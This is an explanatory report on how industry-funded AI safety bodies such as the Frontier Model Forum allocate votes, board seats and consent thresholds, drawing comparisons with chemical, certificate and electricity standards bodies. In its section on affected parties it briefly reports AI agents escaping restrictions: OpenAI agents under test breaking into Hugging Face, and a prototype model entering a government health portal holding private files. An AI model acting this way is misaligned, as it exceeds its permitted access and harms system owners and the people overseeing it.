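# Who decides in industry-funded AI safety bodies: voting rights, consent thresholds and the representation of users and the public

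## What these bodies decide, and who is affected

An industry-funded AI safety body is an organisation that sets AI safety practices, tests AI systems or circulates warnings about them, and gets most of its budget from the companies whose products or conduct it deals with. Rival companies have practical reasons to fund one. Test results are only comparable if every developer runs the same test. A developer that holds back a risky model on its own may also lose customers to a competitor that does not, which a common rule would prevent. But the body makes decisions about the same companies that fund it, and many of the other people affected pay nothing and may have no part in those decisions.

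Governments do some of the same work. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the Department of Commerce, evaluates AI models at public expense, and its officials answer to the Secretary of Commerce. People in the industry doubt that it has the expertise or the money to examine increasingly complex systems, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Unlike a government office or a joint body, a company's own safety board, such as a committee of directors that reviews models before release, decides only for that company.

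Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or safety practices. Some run on donations, but their independence from the industry varies. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer on their own), has taken no money from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of the leading ones. It does make significant free use of those companies' models, and they have given it access for its evaluations, which a developer may be able to withhold even if it gives no money. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies the trajectory of AI, gets most of its income from grants and donations but also takes some from large AI companies such as Google, according to its *support us* page.

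### The main bodies

Four industry bodies stand out in 2026, one of them still a plan. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Its member firms fund it through fees (Frontier Model Forum, *Our mission*). MLCommons is an engineering consortium that builds benchmarks, which are standard tests that give different systems comparable scores. It lists its membership classes and their prices in *Get Involved*. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, announced the Appia Foundation, which is to write criteria for assessing AI systems.

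Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its membership rules were still undecided in September 2026, 李 reported in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

| Body | Who pays | What it does | Are its governing rules public? |
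|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member firms, through fees | Identifies good safety practice, supports research, shares information | In part: membership criteria and the make-up of the board |
| MLCommons | Member organisations, through dues; academics and individuals join free | Builds benchmarks, including tests of AI risk and reliability | In part: dues and voting rights for each class of member |
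| Appia Foundation | Not stated at launch; the thirteen initial members are all companies | Writes criteria for assessing AI models, systems and processes | In part: its parent, the Linux Foundation, has public bylaws |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Not announced | Would set benchmarks for companies' safety promises and support testing before release | No |

The last column limits what anyone can claim about these bodies. An organisation's bylaws, its internal rules, would settle most questions about who decides, but many AI bodies do not publish theirs. In its account of its governance, the Forum names an executive director and a board of members' representatives, but does not say how many of them must agree. MLCommons lists which members can vote but not how many votes a decision needs. What outsiders know about the planned authority comes mostly from reporters' unnamed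 sources. None of this is evidence that the paying companies control every decision. A body can act fairly under unpublished rules, but outsiders have to trust that it does.

### Six decisions

A decision right is the power to make, approve or block a particular decision. A safety body can take six kinds of decision:

1. Whom to admit. The Forum, for instance, asks applicants for evidence that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, and for at least three years of financial support, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*.
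2. What rule to adopt. Appia's criteria are rules in this sense, since an assessor will use them to judge whether an AI system conforms to a standard. OpenAI, whose own models such criteria could cover, helped found Appia, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.
3. What to test. Somebody has to choose which dangers matter and which questions or tasks stand in for them.
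4. What to publish. The same result can go out with the developer's name on it, disappear into an average, or stay among the members.
5. What to conclude about an incident. An incident review is an inquiry into a failure or near miss that establishes what happened and what should change. The break-in of July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code, called for one.
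6. Whom to sanction. A body may be able to fine a member, expel it or withdraw a certificate. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers in the United States, can fine and expel firms. It is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning a body run or funded by an industry that makes and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under a government agency. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring a body on the same model, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

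Different people can hold each of these rights, even within one organisation. Under the Linux Foundation's bylaws, the executive director admits new members unless the board has resolved otherwise, while the board approves membership fees. At MLCommons, anyone can volunteer for the group that assembles safety tests, without experience or education in the field, according to MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability*. Only representatives of voting members can stand and vote in board elections, according to MLCommons' *Join Our Community*, so a volunteer may shape the wording of a test but have no say over the board.

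These decisions also affect one another. Whoever admits members decides who will vote later, and a body can publish results only from the tests it chose to run. A company that helped choose those tests can therefore do well even if it loses every vote on publication.

### Voice, vote and veto

To illustrate these distinctions, suppose six developers, A to F, found a safety body and share its costs. Each is a payer, a company that funds such a body through fees, dues or contracts. The body tests how readily each company's model helps an attacker break into a computer network. Five models almost always refuse, but F's model helps in one attempt out of three. The six developers must decide whether to publish the results with company names, which would lose F customers and perhaps attract a regulator's attention.

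An affected party is a person or organisation that bears the consequences of a decision without funding the body. Examples include a hospital that uses F's model and a company whose network an attacker might break into with the model's help.

If F has a voice, it has the right to be heard. It can argue that the test was faulty, which may well be true, and then the others decide. The hospital could have a voice too, for example through a seat on an advisory body. The board consults such a body but isn't bound by its advice, so the body's members have influence only as far as the directors choose to listen. In their launch text, *Our purpose*, the founders of the Frontier Model Forum promised an advisory board with a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives.

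If F has a vote, it has one of six, and its power to block a proposal depends on the consent threshold, the share of votes a proposal needs to pass. F needs two allies to stop publication if four of the six companies must agree to publish, and one ally if five must agree. The smallest group that can stop a proposal by refusing consent, called the blocking minority, is therefore three companies under the lower threshold and two under the higher.

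A veto is the power to block a decision alone, and a unanimity rule gives one to every member. A company might also hold a veto that appears nowhere in the bylaws, if the contract under which it handed over its model for testing allows publication only with its agreement. Someone who read only the voting rules would then wrongly conclude that the majority decides.

The other five companies, A to E, can't be relied on to vote as the hospital would wish. They have a reason to embarrass a competitor, but also a reason to protect it, because next year's bad result may be their own and a scandal about one model can frighten customers away from all of them. Which motive is stronger is an empirical question, and probably depends on how close the companies' scores are. Either way, the hospital's safety affects the vote only if one of the funding companies happens to care about it.

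At MLCommons, large nonprofits and government bodies pay the same dues as large companies but have no vote, while academics can vote without paying. Tying votes to payment is therefore a choice made by whoever writes a body's rules.

### Who bears the consequences

Users are the most obvious affected parties, but the word covers people in very different positions. A bank that uses an AI system to judge loan applications chose to buy it, but an applicant whom the system turns down did not choose it and may not know it exists. Craig Shank, Appia's executive director, justified the foundation's work by pointing to people whose loans, schools and jobs AI systems now help decide. Appia's thirteen initial members include Mastercard and Siemens, which use AI in their own industries, so business users have a place there. Another member is Armilla AI, whose chief executive wants evidence that insurers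 can use to price AI risk. None of the initial members is an association of borrowers, parents or employees.

An AI agent may break into systems whose owners have no relationship with its developer. In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model got round its restrictions during training and entered a section of an Australian government health-statistics portal that held private files. OpenAI did not alert the government until September, when it wrote to a general email inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The Australian government called the disclosure inadequate and in November announced that it would legislate to require rapid notification, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Few victims of a break-in can respond by changing the law,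 and a small business would have had to rely on the developer to tell it and on someone seeing the message.

The Australian case also involves a conflict over how developers' incident reports may be used. The government's review recommended exploring protections that would encourage companies to report incidents and near misses. Piper Alderman notes that the announcement left out one such protection, a limit on how the authorities may use what a company discloses. Developers have good reason to want that limit, since a frank report can be used as evidence against them. The owner of the damaged system may want that evidence to claim compensation. The limit could benefit the public if it leads companies to report near misses they would otherwise not disclose, but it could harm the public if it shields a careless developer.

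Workers have a stake because AI systems screen, supervise or replace them, and developers' own employees also have one because their pay depends on the next release. Smaller developers worry that a safety rule that a large company can meet with a department of specialists may keep them out of the market. 李 reports that some people in the industry already fear that the planned standards authority will become a barrier to entry and leave makers of open-source models, which anyone may download and modify, with little part in writing the standards. This fear can be both sincere and self-serving, because a weak developer has the same reason to complain about a good rule as about a bad one.

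The general public is the largest group and the hardest to consult. The Frontier Model Forum concentrates on significant risks to public safety, including chemical, biological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats. Such harm would fall mostly on people who have neither funded a safety body nor used the model involved. Their interests conflict with the funders' most clearly over delaying a release. The company bears the cost of the delay itself, while the benefit of avoiding an accident is spread across everyone, in shares too small for most people to notice.

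These groups would not all vote the same way if they had votes. After F's bad result, the hospital that uses the model wants the score at once so that it can switch to another. A company whose network has the weakness that the test exploited wants the details withheld until it has fixed the problem. Small firms that build products on F's model could lose business through no fault of their own and might prefer that the result stay private. Outside researchers want the method as well as the score, because nobody can check the score without it. Some boards reserve a seat for a public member, who has a vote and no material tie to the regulated industry. That member would still have to choose between the interests of the hospital and those of the company with the unrepaired network.

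## Who pays, who may join and who sits on the board

Funding an organisation gives a company control over it when the organisation's rules attach votes to the money. In many industry bodies, paying the fee makes a company a member, and the members choose the directors, who decide everything that the bylaws do not reserve for someone else. A university's donors, by contrast, usually have no vote on what it teaches.

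The directors' power to decide whatever the bylaws don't assign to someone else matters because nobody can foresee every decision. Bylaws may require members to approve a merger or give an outside panel the final decision on a disputed test. But eventually a question will arise that the drafters never considered, such as whether to warn the customers of a member whose model has a dangerous flaw. The board will then decide, and anyone who cannot choose a director will have no vote on the matter.

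### One company, one director

The Frontier Model Forum does not appear to have published its bylaws, but tax-exempt organisations in the United States file an annual return, Form 990, which includes questions about governance. Siviq, a website that reproduces these returns, has the Forum's for its first year, July 2023 to June 2024. The Forum reported a single class of voting members, each with the right to appoint one director. It also reported that none of its governance decisions needed approval from members or anyone else outside the board. Based on these answers, the member companies' power was limited to choosing directors, who made the governance decisions.

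The return names the first year's directors, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* names a later set, with their jobs.

| Company | Director in the 2023–24 return | Director in the 2024–25 annual report | Job of the later director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | None listed | Nicole Foster | Director, Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Jack Clark until October 2023; Michael Sellitto | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
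| Google | Nicklas Lundblad | Owen Larter | Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
| Meta | None listed | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Natasha Crampton | Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Anna Makanju | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each replaced their director and kept their seat, so the seats evidently belong to the companies. A director who voted against her employer's wishes could presumably lose her seat, although no public document gives the rules for removal.

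The return also classes four of the five voting directors as independent. On Form 990, this means roughly that the organisation does not pay them and that they have no significant business dealings with it. An OpenAI executive who draws no salary from the Forum can therefore count as independent of the Forum, despite having ties to the industry. The fifth voting director was apparently Chris Meserole, the Forum's paid executive director, since the return also lists him as a director. The later annual report does not list him as a board member, so it is unclear whether he still has a vote.

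Company directors spent an average of one hour a week on the Forum, compared with Meserole's forty. The staff must therefore do most of the drafting and organising, and the board may well approve much of what they propose. This gives the staff some influence, but they depend on the directors for their budget, so they have a reason to propose things the directors will accept.

Every director signs a yearly statement that she has read the Forum's conflict-of-interest policy and will comply with it, and certain people must disclose financial interests and family ties. Disclosure can expose a director who steers a contract to a relative, but it does little about one who votes on whether to publish her own employer's bad test result, because the other directors already know who employs her.

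### What a business league may do

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax-exempt category for business leagues such as chambers of commerce and trade associations. A business league promotes the common interests of a line of business. It may not pay out profits to its members, but they can fill every seat on its board and it may lobby on their behalf. A charity, which falls under section 501(c)(3), must serve charitable or other public purposes and faces much tighter legal limits on lobbying. The Forum's tax status allows it to give a board seat to a patients' group or a professor but doesn't require it to.

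The Frontier Model Forum states that it does not lobby, and in its first return it reported no more than $2,000 of in-house lobbying. It does advise governments, however. Its *Publications* list includes testimony to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives in June 2026 and five written comments to American authorities, including one on the security of AI agents. Answering officials' questions differs from campaigning for a bill, but it gives the Forum, whose board members all come from companies, a regular way to reach the people who write the rules.

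### What membership costs and who qualifies

Members' dues came to $2 million in 2023–24, and the Forum's only other income that year was $1,096. Its revenue rose to $3 million the following year. Neither the return nor the annual report gives the fee for a single company, but a flat fee of $500,000 a year would explain the totals. That is $2 million divided among the four founders, or $3 million divided among six members after Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum was also owed exactly $500,000 at the end of the first year. The companies may have paid unequal amounts, but if this guess is right, the minimum commitment of three years comes to $1.5 million.

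The Forum spent just over $1 million in its first year, a fifth of it on lawyers, and ended the year with net assets of $974,676, almost enough to fund another year at the same rate. Losing one member would therefore not have closed it, although losing several might have. A company can gain influence beyond its vote by threatening to leave. If the three-year commitment is binding, it weakens that threat, because a company that dislikes a safety recommendation cannot stop paying the next month.

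For most outsiders, the Frontier Model Forum's other membership conditions are a bigger obstacle than the fee. Besides having the required capability and paying the fee, a member must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing them. It must also have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a model's deployment, and support safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society. A developer that dismisses the risks could not honestly meet these conditions.

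The Frontier Model Forum interprets its capability requirement somewhat loosely. When Amazon and Meta joined, it explained that members had to show they were deploying frontier models or "actively building toward" them. Its definition of a frontier model also covers more than the best current systems, since a general-purpose model qualifies if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. A second-tier developer might therefore be admitted, but a hospital, a university laboratory or a consumers' association could hardly qualify, however much it offered to pay, and without membership it cannot appoint a director.

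It is less clear who judges applications. The Forum wrote in its tax return that voting members have "the exclusive right to appoint members". This could mean that existing member companies admit new ones, but "members" could also loosely mean board members, since the Forum was answering a question about how directors get their seats. The Forum's membership criteria do not cover what happens if a company drops its safety reviews after joining. If the Forum never checks again, the criteria restrain a company only when it applies for membership.

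### The advisory board

Outsiders were supposed to advise the Frontier Model Forum, without a vote. At the launch in July 2023, the founders promised an advisory board to help guide the Forum's strategy and priorities, and expected to set it up "over the coming months". *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* repeated the promise in October, again for the coming months. In September 2024 the Forum's website still described a global advisory board that would inform its work, with leaders from academia and civil society. By September 2026 the Forum had removed that passage but kept its description of an operating board of company representatives.

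Nothing public indicates that the Forum ever appointed the advisory board. None of the thirteen items in its news list, which goes back to the launch, announces one, and the annual report names only the six company directors. The Forum may have consulted a group privately. It has not publicly explained why it dropped the passage, and the change of wording alone doesn't show whether the companies decided against the board, failed to recruit anyone or let the idea lapse.

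Outsiders take part in the Forum's work in other ways. Its group on AI and biology meets every two months with biosafety experts from inside and outside the member companies, and those meetings informed three of its published briefs. The Forum has also asked for public comment, open until 21 December 2026, on a method for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The staff would then review the comments "in consultation with our members", according to the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*.

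Both arrangements let outsiders comment on a subject the Forum has already chosen. An advisory board on strategy could have questioned that choice and asked, for example, why the Forum works so much on biological and cyber threats and so little on AI systems that screen job applicants. The directors could still have ignored the advice, but board members with standing of their own might then have resigned or complained in public. An advisory body's influence comes mostly from that pressure.

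### Who awards the AI Safety Fund's grants

The AI Safety Fund pays outside researchers to develop ways of testing frontier models. At $12 million, it is four times the Forum's revenue for 2024–25. The Forum's four founding companies contributed to it, as did three philanthropies (Schmidt Sciences and the Packard and McGovern foundations) and Jaan Tallinn, an investor who has long financed work on AI risk.

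At first the companies kept some distance from the grants. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit separate from the Forum, administered the fund. An advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people experienced in awarding grants was to support it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the first round, opened in April 2024, went to researchers whom the fund had approached. Twelve recipients shared $4 million. The Forum's tax return for that year shows no spending on grants, which is consistent with someone else managing the money.

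In June 2025 the Meridian Institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The closure led to the change, and there is no evidence that the companies pushed for it, but the fund no longer has a separate organisation between its funders and the grants. The Forum awarded the second round in November 2025, giving more than $5.2 million to eleven recipients. It chose them from over 100 proposals through what its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* calls "a rigorous review process". The Forum's annual report describes the takeover without mentioning the advisory committee. The executive director and his staff now run the fund and answer to a board with seats for six AI companies but none for the philanthropic donors.

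Whoever controls research money can decide what gets tested. With support from the fund, the research group SecureBio built a set of 322 questions that measure how well a model can help someone with practical problems in a virology laboratory. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. Such tests can produce unwelcome results for the companies that paid for them, so company money does not rule out critical research. Outsiders would find it much harder to notice bias in what the fund turns down, because a proposal to study a harm the companies would rather not measure could be rejected along with many others without anyone outside the review knowing why.

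### Bodies with several classes of member

The Forum has one kind of member, and each member has one seat. Other bodies sell membership in tiers, so a larger fee can buy more control. The Coalition for Secure AI, founded in July 2024 under the standards organisation OASIS Open, develops shared methods for securing AI systems. Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and PayPal were its founding premier sponsors, the highest tier. Premier sponsors have representatives on the governing board, which sets the coalition's direction. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon joined at the launch as ordinary sponsors. People who pay nothing can contribute to the technical work and may influence a document's wording, but this does not give them a seat on the board.

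Under this arrangement, paying companies differ in influence from one another as well as from the public. Anthropic has its own seat on the Forum's board, but when the coalition launched, Anthropic was a tier below PayPal. A company's influence therefore depends on both the tier it pays for and its knowledge of frontier models.

Membership tiers can also bring in organisations that the Forum's criteria would exclude. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which develops technical standards for AI agents and isn't a safety body, reported 180 members in May, in classes that include Gold, Silver and Associate. Stripe, a payments company, joined as a Gold member. Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products for consumers, joined as an Associate, alongside universities, the government of New South Wales and the US Army. The name of its membership class doesn't show whether Consumer Reports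 can vote. At MLCommons, for instance, large nonprofits can be members but have no vote.

### What happened in the chemical industry

AI safety bodies are too new and too few for researchers to compare the results of different boards. The chemical industry has a longer record. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American producers' trade body, made its members adopt Responsible Care, a set of codes for running plants safely and reducing pollution. Companies funded and governed the programme. In its early years it did not require outside certification and had no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

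King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the plants of Responsible Care members with those of chemical companies outside the programme. They used the emissions that plants must report to a federal database, weighted each chemical by toxicity, and adjusted for each plant's size and line of business. Between 1987 and 1996, the members improved no faster than the other companies and, if anything, more slowly.

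Such a comparison is weakened by the fact that companies chose whether to belong. Firms with stubborn pollution problems may have had the most to gain from a good name, so slow progress could have been a reason for joining rather than a result of it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this by using only the variation in membership that was unrelated to a plant's own pollution. With data from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that participation raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent relative to comparable plants, a worse result for the programme than King and Lenox had found. Their estimate depends on having identified that variation correctly, which nobody can fully verify.

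The same two researchers found a much more favourable result for accidents, which participation made less likely. One possible explanation is that a company pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, while the neighbours breathe most of its pollution. Members would then follow the codes more carefully where they stood to lose. By the same reasoning, AI developers might cooperate well to prevent the theft of their models, but less well to prevent harm to people who have no contract with them. This prediction extrapolates from chemical plants, and no one has tested it on AI companies.

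These studies also do not isolate the effect of who sat on the board. All the members belonged to one association with one set of rules, so the studies could not compare it with a programme that had public directors. King and Lenox blamed the absence of sanctions. A board with public members might have introduced sanctions sooner, but the programme might also have had fewer member companies.

### The case for letting the payers decide

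In their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the Forum's founders justified the body by saying it would draw on its members' technical and operational expertise for the benefit of everyone working on AI. This is a reasonable argument, because a developer's staff have seen how a safeguard fails under attack, often months before anyone outside has used the model. A board without such people could demand a test that is impossible to run or that any model would pass.

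That argument better explains who should be in the working groups than who should be on the board. Judging by their titles, four of the Forum's six directors work in policy or public affairs. They can presumably ask an engineer when they need to know how a test works, and a public member could do the same.

Confidentiality is a stronger argument for keeping public directors off the board. Under a March 2025 agreement, the Forum's members share information about weaknesses in their models, and a careless remark could give an attacker a working method. In a brief on biological tests, they also set out which findings they think should go to the public, which only to trusted experts, and which to nobody outside. Some secrecy is plainly necessary, but the companies deciding how widely to share a finding are also the ones it could embarrass. A public director could sign the same confidentiality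 agreement as the other directors, or stay out of discussions about weaknesses that have not been fixed and still vote on the budget, the admission of members and the choice of subjects.

The hardest of the three arguments to answer is that companies may refuse to join. No law obliges a developer to belong to the Forum, and a company that expects outsiders to publish its failures can stay out and withhold its data and its fee. If no developers joined, even a perfectly balanced board would have little to decide. It is uncertain how many outside votes the companies would accept. At MLCommons they pay dues even though academics who pay nothing can vote, so they evidently accept some sharing of votes. They might be less willing to share votes in a body that could publish the failures of a model they have not yet released.

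## How many members must agree

A company's risk in sharing votes with outsiders depends on the consent threshold. Three public members on a board of nine can block a proposal that needs seven votes, but not one that needs six. The number of seats, the threshold and which members tend to vote together largely determine who can pass or block a proposal.

### Majorities, abstentions and quorums

A simple majority means more than half of the votes. On a board of six paying members, a simple majority and a two-thirds majority both require four votes, so a company that bargains for a two-thirds rule gains nothing over a simple majority. A three-quarters rule requires five votes, because three-quarters of six is 4.5, and unanimity requires all six.

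If a board has n seats and a proposal needs q votes, s members voting together can pass it alone when s is at least q. They can block it when s is greater than n − q, because fewer than q members then remain. With six seats and a threshold of five, n − q is one, so any two members can block a proposal, which is why developer F needed only one ally in the earlier example.

Bylaws also have to state whether the threshold is a share of the votes cast or of all members. If two of the six companies abstain and the others split three to one in favour, the proposal has 75 per cent of the votes cast but the support of only half the members. It passes if the bylaws require two-thirds of votes cast, and fails if they require two-thirds of all members. Under the second rule, abstaining has the same effect as voting no, so a company can help block a safety rule without openly opposing it.

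A quorum is the number of members who must take part for a vote to count. Under the default rules in most American states, a majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present can act. Four members of a six-member board could therefore meet and pass a proposal by three votes to one, with only half the board in favour. A quorum of five stops four members from acting alone, but it also gives opponents another way to block a proposal. Two companies that would lose a vote by four to two can prevent it by not attending.

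### Six payers and three public members

Now suppose three public members join the six payers, giving the board nine seats. A simple majority is five votes, two-thirds is six and three-quarters is seven. If the payers vote together, they can pass any measure that requires five or six votes without the public members' support. They need one public member's vote to reach seven, two to reach eight and all three to reach nine.

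The Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed in 1965, measures this kind of influence. A voter's index is the number of possible vote combinations in which switching their vote would change the result, divided by the sum of these numbers for all voters.

Suppose the threshold is seven votes and the payers act as a single voter with six, alongside three public members with one vote each. The public members can vote yes or no in eight combinations (2 × 2 × 2). In seven of them at least one public member votes yes, so the bloc's vote decides the result. In the eighth, all three vote no and the proposal fails whatever the bloc does. Each public member's vote decides the result in only one case, when the bloc votes yes and the other two public members vote no. That makes ten deciding votes in total (7 + 1 + 1 + 1), so the bloc has 70 per cent of the influence and each public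 member has 10 per cent.

If eight votes are required, the bloc needs at least two of the three public members to vote yes, which happens in four of the eight combinations of their votes. A public member's vote matters only when the bloc and exactly one of the other two public members vote yes, which can happen in two ways. The bloc's count is therefore four, and each public member's is two. If nine votes are required, every voter's count is one, because a vote matters only when everyone else has voted yes.

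| Votes needed, out of nine | Smallest group that can block | Index of the payers' bloc | Index of each public member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 members | 100% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 members | 100% | 0% |
| 7 | 3 members | 70% | 10% |
| 8 | 2 members | 40% | 20% |
| 9 | 1 member | 25% | 25% |

The calculation treats each vote as a coin toss, so all combinations are equally likely. Real directors read the same evidence and often agree. If the three public members also always voted together, each side would need the other when seven votes are required, and the split would be 50–50 instead of 70–30. Public members might also usually agree with the companies. If each independently supported nine in ten of the bloc's proposals, the bloc would fail to find an ally only once in a thousand votes.

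The other assumption, that the payers vote together, is doubtful for companies that compete. Suppose the board must decide how long a developer should wait before releasing a model, so that outsiders can test it. The six companies would accept waits of up to 90, 60, 45, 30, 14 and 0 days, and each votes for any wait within its limit. On a board of payers alone with a threshold of four, the longest wait that can pass is 30 days. If three public members who would accept 90 days join the board and the threshold becomes five of nine, the longest wait that can pass doubles to 60 days, with the votes of the public members and the two most willing companies. The members of the public have this effect even though the index assigns them no influence at that threshold.

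Public members with too few votes to stop a united industry can therefore still affect the outcome when industry members disagree. But they can do so only on proposals that reach a vote, and the index does not account for who writes those proposals.

### Separate majorities for each group

Another way to protect a small group is to count its votes separately. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks the site's identity using a digital certificate supplied by an organisation called a certificate issuer. Certificate issuers and browser makers agree on common requirements in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body with no regulatory power over its members.

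Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Bylaws*, a proposal needs at least two-thirds of the votes cast by issuers and at least half plus one of the votes cast by browser makers and other companies whose software relies on certificates. At least one member of each group must vote yes. The vote is valid only if more than half of the active members take part, and the forum counts active members by attendance at its last three meetings. Abstentions count towards this quorum but not towards approval (CA/Browser Forum, 2019).

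The two groups differ greatly in size. Twenty-one issuers and four software makers voted on a change to the bylaws, all in favour, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot Forum-12* (2020). Coclin (2022), the forum's chair, announced the same numbers for a later ballot, although this time Apple and Google voted and Cisco and Microsoft did not.

If the forum pooled those 25 votes and required a simple majority, the issuers could pass any proposal by themselves. Under separate majorities, they also need the votes of three of the four software makers. Two software makers can therefore block a proposal that the other 23 voters support, while it takes eight issuers to block one.

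The exact wording also matters in small groups. In the 2019 ballot only three software makers voted. Read literally, "half plus one" of three is 2.5, so all three had to agree and each had a veto. If the phrase just means a majority, two were enough. All three voted yes, so the forum did not have to decide which reading was correct.

Only issuers and software makers can vote, so website owners and people who use browsers have no say in the result. Anyone who accepts the forum's intellectual-property terms can register as an interested party, join working groups and post to the public mailing list, but the voting members can withdraw that status at their discretion. Members must send their votes to the public list, so outsiders can see how each company voted.

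An AI body could similarly require one majority among developers and another among hospitals, banks and other organisations that use their models. These organisations could then block a weak testing standard even if developers outnumbered them five to one. They could also block a strong standard that would make the models more expensive or delay their release. People affected by the models, such as loan applicants, would still have no vote.

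### The electricity ballot

Customers have votes at the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the power grid. NERC divides voters into ten segments, including owners of transmission lines, generators, large customers, small customers and government bodies. A draft of NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2018) rules out financial barriers to voting, and voters do not have to belong to any organisation.

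Each segment has the same weight, however many people vote in it, unless very few do. NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024) sets out the calculation:

- A segment's share in favour is its yes votes divided by its yes and no votes together.
- Its weight is 1 if it casts at least ten yes and no votes. With fewer, each vote adds 0.1 to the weight, so four votes give a weight of 0.4.
- The overall result is the sum of weight × share in favour across all segments, divided by the sum of the weights.

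A NERC standard needs a two-thirds majority of the weighted vote to pass. At least 75 per cent of the people who signed up for that ballot must also respond, and an abstention counts as a response (NERC, 2008).

| Segment | Yes | No | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 200 | 40 | 0.833 |
| Regional grid operators | 8 | 2 | 0.800 |
| Utilities that supply customers | 60 | 35 | 0.632 |
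| Utilities that depend on others' transmission lines | 50 | 20 | 0.714 |
| Generators | 7 | 10 | 0.412 |
| Brokers, aggregators and marketers | 6 | 4 | 0.600 |
| Large customers | 0 | 0 | Not counted |
| Small customers | 0 | 0 | Not counted |
| Regulators and other government bodies | 8 | 2 | 0.800 |
| Regional reliability organisations | 7 | 3 | 0.700 |

The eight shares add up to 5.491, an average of 0.686. That is just over two-thirds, so the standard passed. Of the individual yes and no votes, 75 per cent were in favour, so the weighting made the result much closer. Three generators switching from yes to no would have been enough to defeat the standard, compared with 38 transmission owners.

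The customers in this example lost their influence by not voting. None of the ten small customers who had signed up responded, and the only large customer abstained. If turnout is high in all ten segments, the six made up of grid operators, utilities and power companies hold 60 per cent of the weight, which is less than the two-thirds they need. Without the two customer segments, the same six hold 75 per cent and can reach two-thirds alone. The same thing could happen in an AI body that reserved a fifth of its votes for users, since developers employ people to attend such meetings and most users do not.

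In NERC's second example, a standard receives 83 per cent of the weighted vote but still fails because only 64 per cent of the people who signed up to vote responded. Opponents of a popular standard may therefore be more likely to block it by not responding than by voting no.

In February 2026, NERC's board accepted reforms to this system that are meant to speed up standards writing. Mitchell expected NERC to start phasing them in from May (*NERC Standard Modernization Effort Moves to Implementation Phase*). According to Curry, the plan would merge some voting segments and replace the large pool of voters with a body of about 24 members (*How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development?*). Some utilities object that they will have less say. Small customers may find it easier to fill one seat than to organise a segment, but they could lose their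 own vote if they share that seat with other interests.

### When members cannot agree

A failed ballot at NERC does not always end work on a standard, because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can order NERC to produce one. FERC must also approve a standard before it becomes mandatory. In July 2026 it told NERC to file standards for data centres and other large computing sites by 31 December, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*. FERC's chairman said that such sites threaten the stability of the grid because they can change their demand almost instantly.

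The proposed standards had passed their final ballot by mid-October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). Voters knew that a regulator had set a deadline. The standards would cover computing sites of 50 megawatts or more that connect to the grid at 100 kilovolts or above, but then still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*).

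NERC has also provided for deadlock. Its *2023 Standards ROP Revisions Compliance Filing* describes new rules that let its trustees direct the writing of a needed standard if the usual process fails to produce one. A blocking minority can still cause delay, but it can't count on keeping the old rules for ever. An AI body with neither a regulator above it nor trustees with a similar power could not override two companies that refused to agree.

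### Balance rules

A balance rule caps the share of votes that any one interest group may hold. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits organisations that write standards, gives a traditional test of balance in its *Essential Requirements*. If a standard concerns safety, no single interest category should make up more than a third of the committee that votes on it. For other standards, no category should have a majority. The usual categories are producers, users and people with a general interest. A committee that falls short has to look for members from the missing groups.

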